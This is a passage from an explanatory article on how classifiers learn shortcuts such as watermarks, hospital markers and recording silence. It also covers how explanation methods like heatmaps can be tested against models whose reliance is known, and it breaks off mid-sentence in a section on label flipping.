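# Finding Out What a Successful Classifier Has Learned, and Testing Explanation Methods Where the Answer Is Known

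## What does it mean to ask what a classifier has actually learned?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of categories. Many classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect examples (the training set), label each one with its correct category, and run a training procedure that gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on most of the examples. The trained network has some rule for telling the categories apart, but the rule is spread across the weights and nobody has written it down.

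Explanation methods are procedures that report what a trained model's outputs depend on, or how the model computes them. Researchers build them because the usual way of checking a classifier does not show either.

The usual check uses a held-out test set of labelled examples, often a random portion of the original collection, that played no part in training. A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so its score on them means little. Test accuracy is the fraction of held-out examples on which the classifier's answer matches the label. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a good score as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same source. But the score depends only on the answers and labels, not on how the classifier arrived at those answers.

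### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a company wants a program that recognises photographs of horses. It has 1,000 photographs, half of horses and half of cars, boats and cats. One photographer took all the horse pictures and printed a small name tag in the corner of each. No other picture has a tag. The developers train the program on 800 pictures and hold out 200 for testing.

Training might produce a network that outputs "horse" whenever a picture shows hooves, or one that outputs "horse" whenever there is a tag in the corner. Something close to the second happened with a real classifier of horse images. Hooves belong to the intended concept, which is the property the developers want the classifier to detect. The tag is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but isn't part of the intended concept. The table adds 200 new pictures from other photographers,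 some of whom tag their work.

| Picture | Test set | New pictures | Hooves rule | Tag rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, tag | 100 | 10 | horse | horse |
| Horse, no tag | 0 | 90 | horse | no horse |
| No horse, tag | 0 | 30 | no horse | horse |
| No horse, no tag | 100 | 70 | no horse | no horse |

Both rules classify all 200 test pictures correctly. On the new pictures, the hooves rule still gets all 200 right, but the tag rule gets only 80 right (40%), which is worse than tossing a coin.

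Test accuracy could not have shown which of the two rules the classifier had learned. On any picture where two rules give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of pictures on which their answers differ. Here that share is zero, and it would stay zero if the company bought another 20,000 pictures from the same photographers. If the test set had included two tagless horses, the accuracies could have differed by at most one percentage point, which most developers would ignore. Labelling errors would not separate the rules either. If somebody mislabelled six of the test pictures, both rules would fall to 97% because they would be marked wrong on the same six.

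A network could also combine the hooves and the tag in any proportion. Let *h* be 1 if a picture shows hooves and 0 if not, let *t* do the same for the tag, and suppose a network computes the score *s* = *w*·*h* + (1 − *w*)·*t* and answers "horse" when *s* is above one half. In the available pictures *h* and *t* are always equal, so *s* equals *h*, and every value of *w* from 0 to 1 fits the data perfectly. But for a horse with visible hooves and no tag, *s* equals *w*, so the answer depends on a number that the data don't determine. Something else in the training procedure must determine it, and that may be as arbitrary as the random starting weights.

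### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians met this problem before neural networks became common. Many models can be about equally accurate while using different information, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). The name comes from the Japanese film in which witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. Breiman's simplest example was the search for the best equation using five of thirty variables, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. As an illustration, he wrote out three equations with errors within 1% of one another. Only one variable appeared in more than one of them, so the variables that seem to matter depend on which equation is chosen. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

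The effect is easy to reproduce in larger networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. Their test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so ordinary testing barely distinguished them. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary test score did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated pictures.

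More recently, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and kept those whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, these networks gave conflicting answers on up to about half of the test images. An image counts toward that figure if even one network disagrees with the rest, so the figure can be high even when most of the networks agree on each image. D'Amour and colleagues compared their networks two at a time and found that an average pair disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet test images, which is still a lot for models that could not be distinguished by their test scores.

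Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise produces the Rashomon effect. Where chance partly decides the outcome, as in predicting which manholes will catch fire, many models tie because none can do very well. She suggests that the effect may be weaker in image recognition, where a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. That may well be true of the number of ties. But the horse pictures have no noise, and the tie is exact because of how somebody collected the data. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results also suggest that ties survive in image recognition and matter once the pictures change.

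The question "what has the classifier learned?" is about one particular set of weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly accurate explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of equally good models. If the network is retrained with a new seed, the old explanation may no longer apply.

### Kinds of explanation method

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) covers many methods, which differ mostly in what they return to the user.

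Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to one prediction. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heatmap, with the important regions in bright colours. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to calculate the scores. Perturbation methods delete or mask part of the input and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part. Surrogate methods such as LIME fit a simple model that imitates the original near a single input. Shapley methods, borrowed from game theory, average each part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts.

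The perturbation idea works well on the horse example. In a picture of a tagged horse, where *s* is 1, hiding the hooves lowers the score by *w*, and painting over the tag lowers it by 1 − *w*. For a network with *w* = 0.1, the method therefore gives the hooves an importance of 0.1 and the tag 0.9, although the network has the same test accuracy as one with *w* = 0.9. The method succeeds because painting over the tag creates the kind of picture that the collection lacked, a horse without a tag. But a painted-over picture may look like nothing in the training set, and then the paint itself may change the output.

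Concept-based methods work with ideas a person can name, such as "stripes", rather than pixels. They examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes two common forms. Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations to see whether it can detect a concept in them. TCAV represents a concept as a direction among the activations and measures whether moving along it changes the prediction. A probe may detect information about hooves that has no influence on the network's answer.

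Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to its training data by ranking the training examples. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats it, like feature attribution, as an answer to the broad question of which factors a model's behaviour comes from. If the horse classifier labels a tagged car "horse", a good ranking would presumably put tagged horse pictures at the top, and a person would then have to notice what the car has in common with them.

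Other methods try to describe the computation itself. A circuit is the set of internal components of a network, with their connections, that carries out a particular computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes research on circuits, which aims to find what the model computes, from feature attribution, which identifies the features that mattered for a particular prediction. Single components are often hard to interpret because the same one may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt to address this problem. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct the model's activations by combining a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature will mean one thing.

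Looking inside a classifier does not by itself show which of two explanations is right when both fit the data equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". In its toy training data, all the doctors are male and all the males are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron, a single unit of the network, that pushes the output towards the masculine "el". The neuron could be detecting doctors or detecting men. Both descriptions fit the training data equally well, but only the first implies bias. Deciding between them requires sentences where only one description applies, such as sentences about female doctors, just as with hooves and tags.

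### What it takes for an explanation to be right

An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to a person and faithful if it matches what the model does. If the horse classifier follows the tag rule, a heatmap that highlights the animal's legs is plausible but wrong, and a strange-looking one with a bright spot in the corner is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two properties. They argued that asking people to rate explanations can only measure plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

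Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of judging faithfulness by whether explanations help people do a job. Imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Usefulness is worth having, and Sun counts it as a separate quality alongside the other two, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

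Measuring faithfulness requires a right answer to compare with. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two kinds. Data ground truth is the set of known facts about which input features carry information about the label. In the horse collection, both hooves and tags do. Model ground truth is the set of known facts about which features or internal steps a particular model uses, whether or not it should use them. For the horse network, that depends on *w*.

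A classifier can label every image correctly without using all the features that were designed to be relevant. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made artificial images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label by design. A network trained on these images reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. Grading heatmaps by the design of the data would therefore penalise a faithful heatmap for omitting the centre and give full marks to an unfaithful one that highlighted all the objects.

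For this reason, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues grade explanations against the model. They remove part of the input, such as the wings of a cartoon bird, and record how much the output changes. This works even for a poor classifier, because its outputs still depend on something. One of their classifiers scored only 0.63 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and they could still establish what its outputs depended on.

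Nobody knows the model ground truth for most classifiers in use, which is why people want explanations of them. Researchers therefore build testbeds, which are tasks, datasets or models for which they know the correct explanation in advance. They run an explanation method on the testbed as if they did not know the answer, then check whether its output matches the correct explanation.

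## How can a classifier be right for the wrong reasons?

Around 1900, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans became famous for doing arithmetic. He belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, and answered questions by tapping a hoof until he reached the right number. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes him as a scientific sensation. He could answer strangers' questions as well as his owner's, which seemed to rule out a trick.

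The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans usually got it right when the questioner knew it and failed when the questioner didn't. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst concluded that people who knew the answer unknowingly made a tiny movement of the head or body when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw the movement, without doing any arithmetic.

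A horse that counts and a horse that watches people will tap the same number of times as long as the questioner knows the answer, so more ordinary performances would not have told them apart. Pfungst's test did, because it created a situation in which the two explanations predict different results. A photograph of a horse without a tag separates the hooves rule from the tag rule in the same way. Researchers now call a model whose high score depends on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor.

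### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known Clever Hans predictor is a classifier of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that was for years a standard test of object recognition. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local patterns in several regions of a picture and passes the summary to a simple linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet.

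Over all 20 categories, the network's mean average precision was 72%, against 60% for the older model. This measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. On horses the two almost tied, at 81.6% and 80.5%, while on dogs the older model trailed by 34 points. The scores alone gave little reason to be suspicious of the horse result, because the two models also tied on chairs and sofas.

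Lapuschkin and colleagues drew heatmaps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit receives 6 points of relevance, and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activity, they get 4 and 2 points. When the process reaches the pixels, their scores add up to the original output:

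Σ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*),

where *R*ₚ is the relevance of pixel *p* and *f*(*x*) is the model's score for the picture *x*.

The heatmap for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while the one for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. The organisers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that horse photographs there very often had a watermark. Neither the organisers nor the participants had noticed the tags for years.

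The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, and the bright spot vanished from its heatmap while the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network's output hardly changed. The researchers also pasted the tag into the corner of a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it classified the edited one as a horse.

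These edits are good evidence that the tag could decide the classifier's answer, but they involve individual pictures, so they don't show how often it did. The average heatmap over all the horse pictures was also brightest along the bottom and in the lower left corner, which suggests that the classifier often used the tag. But the tag cannot account for the whole score, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied heavily on hurdles. It recognised boats mostly by the water beneath them, and when the researchers showed it a shipwreck on dry land, it labelled the picture "aeroplane".

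Textbooks and talks often make the same point with an older story, which is best treated as a parable. An army trains a program to spot tanks in photographs, but the program learns to recognize the weather or the trees instead, because the pictures with tanks were taken on a different day from those without. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, calls the historical details shaky and points to the horse classifier as a confirmed case.

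### Why training produces shortcuts

Training reduces the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's outputs on the training examples get further from the labels. Like test accuracy, the loss depends only on outputs and labels, so two rules that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss.

When several cues predict the label, neural networks tend to use the ones that are easy to fit, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks, and to neglect more complex features of the object itself. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe this tendency, which researchers call simplicity bias, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

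A calculation with the hooves and tags shows how this can happen. Suppose a model computes the score *s* = *a*·*h* + *b*·3*t*, where *h* and *t* stand for hooves and tag as before. The tag is multiplied by 3 because it always looks the same and sits in the same place, so it produces a stronger signal than hooves do. Training starts with *a* = *b* = 0 and should bring *s* to 1 for horses and 0 for everything else. Each step increases each weight in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the strength of that weight's signal. So *b* grows three times as fast as *a*, and the tag's contribution to the score, 3*b*, is always nine times the hooves' contribution.

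All the horses in this collection have both hooves and a tag, so the error reaches zero when *a* + 3*b* = 1. Training stops there, with the hooves contributing 0.1 and the tag 0.9. The hooves were a perfectly good cue, but their weight was still small when the error reached zero. If the two signals had been equally strong, each would have contributed 0.5.

In real collections, some horses will lack the tag. The tag rule then makes mistakes on the training examples, so using the hooves gives a lower loss. In the small model above, even a few untagged horses would eventually force *b* back to zero. But a large network can memorise the exceptions instead. Delzer and Bender note that when there are few of them, a network can fit each one individually and keep the shortcut for everything else. A shortcut can also be useful without appearing in most of the pictures. Most horse photographs in PASCAL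 VOC lacked the copyright tag, but a picture that had one was very likely to show a horse.

A test set drawn at random from the same collection does not reveal the shortcut, because the shortcut predicts the label equally well there.

The data only partly explain why the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, because the neural network in Lapuschkin and colleagues' comparison did not use it. They suggest two reasons. The Fisher vector classifier keeps a separate summary for each region of the picture, which makes it easy to put a large weight on one corner. The network had first been trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses, so it already had useful features for horses before it was trained on PASCAL pictures. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison cannot separate them, and the network was also trained on the 2012 edition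 of PASCAL VOC rather than the 2007 one.

Earlier training does not always help. Redad Mehdi and collaborators at Case Western Reserve University trained two neural networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns, which materials scientists record by scattering X-rays off a sample. One network had first trained on ImageNet, and the other had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. Both then trained on the same 250 experimental patterns and reached similarly high accuracy. The news site Radar Digital covered the study in October 2026 in *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*.

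Robustness tests and maps of the regions that influenced the networks showed that the network pretrained only on ImageNet relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections, which come from the crystal structure. The networks estimate a quantity rather than choose a category, but the problem is the same. ImageNet contains no diffraction patterns, so pretraining on it probably did little to make the physical signal easier to learn than the noise.

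A classifier can also inherit a shortcut from earlier training. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection without category labels, and train a small classifier on its internal activations. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined what several such models respond to. They used BiLRP, an existing extension of LRP that shows which parts of two pictures lead a model to treat them as similar.

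In two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a printed logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. On photographs of fish, all the models trained without labels responded to the people in the picture and hardly at all to the fish. These results make sense given how the models train. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and words printed in a picture help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle of the frame often remains after cropping.

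Kauffmann and colleagues then measured how much this affected classifiers built on these models. A classifier that used CLIP to distinguish eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% accuracy to 80.5% when they added the logo to every picture. For sixteen kinds of fish, they kept only the photographs with people in them and rebalanced the categories. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. These losses were modest and most answers remained correct, so the classifiers evidently used the truck or the fish to some extent, and not only the logo or the angler.

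### When the source of the data predicts the label

In medicine, the most common shortcut is probably a trace of where the data came from. Sick and healthy people often go to different hospitals, and each hospital has its own machines and procedures. Delzer and Bender describe an early case in which a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays based its predictions on markers specific to each hospital, which worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Other networks relied on the way particular laboratories stained their tissue samples to identify cancer.

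The COVID-19 pandemic made this kind of error likely, because researchers had few images of the new disease and had to combine them with older collections. Kauffmann and colleagues recreated this situation by merging 2,597 chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected between 1992 and 2015, before the disease existed, with 535 from a newer public collection on GitHub. The newer collection included patients with and without COVID-19. They then trained a classifier on the activations of PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP.

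The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 88.6%, but its performance differed greatly between the sources. It classified every NIH image correctly, while among the GitHub images it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. A doctor would need it to distinguish patients whose X-rays come from the same place, and it did this badly on the GitHub images. The researchers examined pairs of COVID-19 images and found that PubMedCLIP treated them as similar because of text printed on both. If the GitHub images of patients without COVID-19 had similar text, that would explain the false alarms, but a few example pairs can't prove it.

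Sound recordings have the same problem. Earlier work found that a classifier could detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt collection. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) checked for the same flaw in five other collections that researchers often use to develop speech tests for disease. They used voice-detection software to separate speech from silence, then trained one classifier on the full recordings and another on the silent parts joined together. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test set.

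The table gives F1 scores for one of the three sets of audio features they tried, with no noise removal. Each score is an average over the categories, weighted by size.

| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
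| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Jouaiti and Ma tested whether a recording reveals where it was made. They used UCLASS, which contains only recordings of people who stutter, so there was no diagnosis to predict. In most cases, the silent parts alone were enough to identify the location. If a hospital recorded its patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, a classifier could easily learn to separate the two groups by room.

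The results for the diseases vary more than the paper's summary suggests. In TORGO, silence predicted dysarthria slightly better than the full recordings did, but the test set was only three people, a fifth of the 15 speakers. In MDVR-KCL, the score fell sharply without speech. In DAIC-WOZ, the two classifiers tied, but this may be because neither found much. About three quarters of the speakers are not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score roughly 0.66.

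The software counted a sound as speech only when its confidence was high, so some faint or slurred speech may have been left in the silence, along with breathing. These sounds would leave traces of the illness in the silence, which should have none.

Jouaiti and Ma also tried to find out which cue was responsible. In TORGO, the features that mattered most to the classifier were related to loudness, which depends partly on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. After they adjusted all the recordings to the same overall loudness and retrained the classifier, it still scored 0.92 on silence, so loudness may have been one shortcut, but there were evidently others.

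These experiments mostly concern data ground truth. They show that silence contains information about the label, but not whether a classifier trained on full recordings uses it. Jouaiti and Ma came closer to an answer by training classifiers on only the first second of each recording, which usually contains no speech in DAIC-WOZ and TORGO, and testing them on full recordings. In DAIC-WOZ the score was 0.75, the same as after training on full recordings with the same features. In TORGO it was 0.73, compared with 0.82 after training on full recordings. So whatever the classifiers learned from the first second is available throughout the recording, but a classifier trained on full recordings could still have learned something else. Jouaiti and Ma say they have not shown that all the performance comes from such cues.

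*Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) reports a more controlled study of photoacoustic imaging, which uses light and ultrasound to show blood vessels. The researchers used images from four devices and two studies of peripheral artery disease. Networks identified the device behind each image with 100% accuracy, even when the devices were the same model. The researchers then varied how strongly the device was correlated with the patient's state of health. When the two were correlated, the networks that were supposed to detect disease used the device's electronic fingerprint. A person looking at the images could notice a copyright tag, but probably not this fingerprint.

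### Checks that need no look inside the model

Pfungst did not have to examine the horse's brain. Developers can likewise test for many shortcuts by changing the inputs and watching the outputs.

The most direct check is to remove the suspected cue or insert it where it doesn't belong, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. Doing both is useful because they show different things. If removing the tag changes the answer, the model relied on the tag for that picture, whereas if adding it to a picture of a car produces "horse", the tag can outweigh everything else in the picture. A second model can serve as a control. The neural network still recognised the horse after the edit, so the researchers could be fairly sure they hadn't just spoiled the photograph.

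This check can miss a shortcut if developers look only at the final answer. The network in the first horse example has the score *s* = *w*·*h* + (1 − *w*)·*t*. If *w* is 0.6, removing the tag from a horse picture lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, which is still above one half, so the answer remains "horse". Adding the tag to a car raises the score from 0 to 0.4, and the answer remains "no horse". The network passes both tests although the tag has 40% of the weight. But when the hooves are half hidden and count as *h* = 0.5, the tag decides the answer, which is "horse" with a tag (0.7) and "no horse" without one (0.3). Developers would have found the shortcut if they had recorded the change in the score.

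A more serious limitation is that somebody has to suspect the cue and be able to edit it. A tag is easy to paint over, but microphone noise spreads through the whole recording, and software that removes it will probably remove other things too. When Jouaiti and Ma cleaned the recordings, some scores rose and others fell, with no clear pattern.

Developers can check for a shortcut without guessing what it is, as long as they know where the intended concept is and can cover it. Jouaiti and Ma cite work by Haynes and colleagues on chest X-rays, in which some COVID-19 classifiers did just as well with the lungs covered. Using only the silent parts of a recording applies the same idea to audio. If accuracy stays high, something outside the hidden region must be enough to predict the label.

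A model may use a region when it is visible even if it still answers correctly when the region is hidden. With *w* = 0.4, the network still answers "horse" when the hooves of a tagged horse are hidden, because the tag contributes 0.6. When the hooves are visible, they contribute the other 0.4. A fall in accuracy does not prove good behaviour either, because the patch used to hide the region may itself change the output, as paint over a tag may. If the patch follows the outline of the lungs, the model can also still use their size and shape.

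Testing on data from another source doesn't require a suspected cue or a known region, and it comes closest to measuring whether the classifier will work for its users. Even a small change in the data can expose a problem. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector of faulty products that compares each photograph with photographs of faultless ones and reports a defect when the difference is large. It reached an F1 score of 0.92. They then replaced the crude method used to resize the photographs with a better one that smooths out jagged edges, and changed nothing else. The score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

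Their heatmaps had already suggested the cause. The detector drew much of its evidence from very fine detail, including detail in the background, and the better software removed that detail. Such problems are common among detectors of this kind. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the heatmaps of several detectors with the marked locations of the defects and found that every detector sometimes relied on the wrong part of the picture.

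Test data from a new source can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut is missing there or points to a different label. More horse photographs from Flickr would probably have had copyright tags too, so the Fisher vector classifier would have done well on them. A fall in accuracy can also have causes other than a shortcut. Patients at another hospital may be older or at an earlier stage of the disease, so even a classifier that relies on the right signs could do worse.

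Developers who cannot get new data can sometimes divide the data they have, for example by hospital or by whether a picture has a tag, and compute accuracy for each group. Dividing the data this way revealed the 40% false-alarm rate in the COVID-19 example. But developers need a record of where each image came from, and the most informative groups are usually tiny. Delzer and Bender found that such groups were often too small to help in choosing between models. If a test set contains only two horses without tags, one mistake changes the accuracy for that group by 50 percentage points.

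## Why can a task with a known answer test an explanation method?

A heatmap could point to the copyright tag without anybody having to suspect it first. That is a good reason to want heatmaps, but only if they are right. To check this on a testbed, researchers can argue as follows:

1. The researchers know what the model relies on when it classifies a certain input.
2. A correct explanation method would report that.
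3. The method reports something else.
4. So the method is wrong about this model and this input.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. What the method reports is easy to check. The claim to know what the model relies on causes most of the problems.

The conclusion covers only one model, but it can refute a broader claim. Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a class of models *F*, to a level γ, if

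*M*(*A*, *f*) ≥ γ for every model *f* in *F*,

where *M* measures how well the output of method *A* matches the truth about *f*. Nobody can try every model in a large class, so no testbed can prove that a method is faithful in this sense. But a single model on which the method scores below γ proves that it isn't, and people who develop heatmap methods usually present them as suitable for a whole class of networks.

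Yang and Kim (2019) add in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This is plausible if the easy test is a simpler version of the real problem, but much less so if it is a different problem.

People can also dispute what a correct method would report, because "importance" has no agreed definition. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, measure different things. They therefore require only that a heatmap not highlight pixels the model ignores or miss pixels it needs, which should hold under any definition. A testbed that also checks whether a method rates a bird's beak as twice as important as its tail depends on a particular definition, and a method may fail only because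 it uses a different one.

### Designing the data is not enough

The simplest testbed is an artificial dataset in which only certain features predict the label. Researchers train a network on it until accuracy is high, then assume that the network uses those features.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) still takes this approach. Its dataset contains circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The correct heatmap is supposed to cover only the shape. The background is unrelated to the class, so a network cannot get high accuracy from it, and penalising a heatmap for highlighting it is fair. Requiring the heatmap to cover the whole shape is less fair, because a network could recognise a square by one corner. A heatmap that showed only that corner would be faithful but would get a lower score.

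Zhang and colleagues' network that used the objects at the edge and ignored those in the centre is an extreme case. They trained it on only two pictures, one for each class. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left, and the other showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right. After training, they tested the network on each object alone. It classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects.

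A network that ignored the centre would do this, because it could not distinguish the two central pictures. A network that gave the centre a small weight might have done the same, though, and a large, varied training set would probably have made half of the design harder to ignore. The example still serves its only purpose, which is to show that perfect accuracy does not guarantee that a network uses every designed feature.

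Checking the supposed answer with an explanation method doesn't help either. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) specifies the importance of every pixel in a set of artificial images. It compares these values with the output of LIME, finds them very similar and concludes that the values are correct. Using the images to grade LIME would then be circular, and using them to grade another method would still depend on whether LIME is correct.

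### The dispute over two earlier benchmarks

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a shortcut by placing every bird in their dataset against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. They trained a network on these pictures, then tested it on the backgrounds alone. It chose the animal paired with the background 97% of the time. They concluded that it had learned the shortcut, and that an ideal heatmap would put all the importance on the background.

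Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it did well on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. So a heatmap that highlighted the dog might have been right, even though the benchmark would have scored it as wrong.

A small model makes it clear why the 97% proves so little. Let *a* be +1 for a bird, −1 for a dog and 0 if there is no animal. Let *b* be +1 for sky, −1 for bamboo and 0 if the background is blank. Suppose a network computes

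*s* = *w*·*a* + (1 − *w*)·*b*

and answers "bird" when *s* is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Any *w* strictly between 0 and 1 gives perfect accuracy on the full pictures, on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone. With *w* = 0.9, the network relies mostly on the animal but still gets every empty background right. A bird in a bamboo forest would at least show which cue has more weight.

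The border between the animal and the background causes another problem. Cutting the dog out of the picture leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background. A network could recognise the dog from that outline, so information in the background region is not necessarily about the background.

Scores in the bird and dog benchmark also depended heavily on the answer key. Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 methods with two keys, using a similarity score on which 1 means that two images are identical. The first key marked the background as important. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, scored only 0.075. The second key weighted the background by the heatmap of the same background without an animal. VarGrad scored 0.98 against this key, the highest of any method. The second key mainly tests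 whether a heatmap stays the same when an animal appears, so a method that made the same mistake with and without the animal could score very well.

The criticism applies less to Yang and Kim's benchmark. They cut out objects of ten kinds and pasted them onto ten kinds of scene, making 1,000 pictures of each combination. Every object therefore appears equally often in every scene, so neither helps predict the other. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A correct method should give the object more importance in the object network than in the scene network.

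Yang and Kim also checked this by editing the pictures. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what you would get by guessing among ten categories, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. With the scenes greyed out, the object network scored 93.1% and the scene network 9.8%.

Zhou and colleagues object mainly to a further experiment, in which Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every picture of some kinds of scene. If every bamboo forest contains a dog and no other scene does, the dog predicts "bamboo forest" perfectly, and an explanation method is supposed to give it high importance. But the bamboo also predicts the label perfectly, so the network can classify the scene without using the dog.

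That is a sound objection to the design, but Yang and Kim had measured what the network did. When they removed the dog, accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%, so the dog evidently mattered in many pictures. Zhou and colleagues reply that a network may fail on edited pictures just because they are unlike its training data. The measurements also cannot support a fine ranking. The fall in accuracy was between 14 and 21 percentage points, with no clear trend, when dogs appeared in up to six of the ten kinds of scene, and close to zero when they appeared in seven or more. These networks can therefore test whether a method detects that the dog has stopped mattering, but hardly whether it detects a gradual decline.

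### Flipping the labels

Zhou and colleagues make the original features nearly useless, so that a network can reach high accuracy only by using a cue that the researchers have added. They start with photographs of two kinds of bird. They keep each photograph's label with probability *r* and otherwise swap it for the other label.

Consider a classifier that has only the original photographs to go on, and let *q* be the share of them on which it agrees with the original label. After the swaps, it is right if it agreed and the label stayed, or if it disagreed and the label changed:

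accuracy = *q*·*r* + (1 − *q*)·(1 − *r*).

This is a weighted average of *r* and 1 − *r*, so on average it cannot exceed

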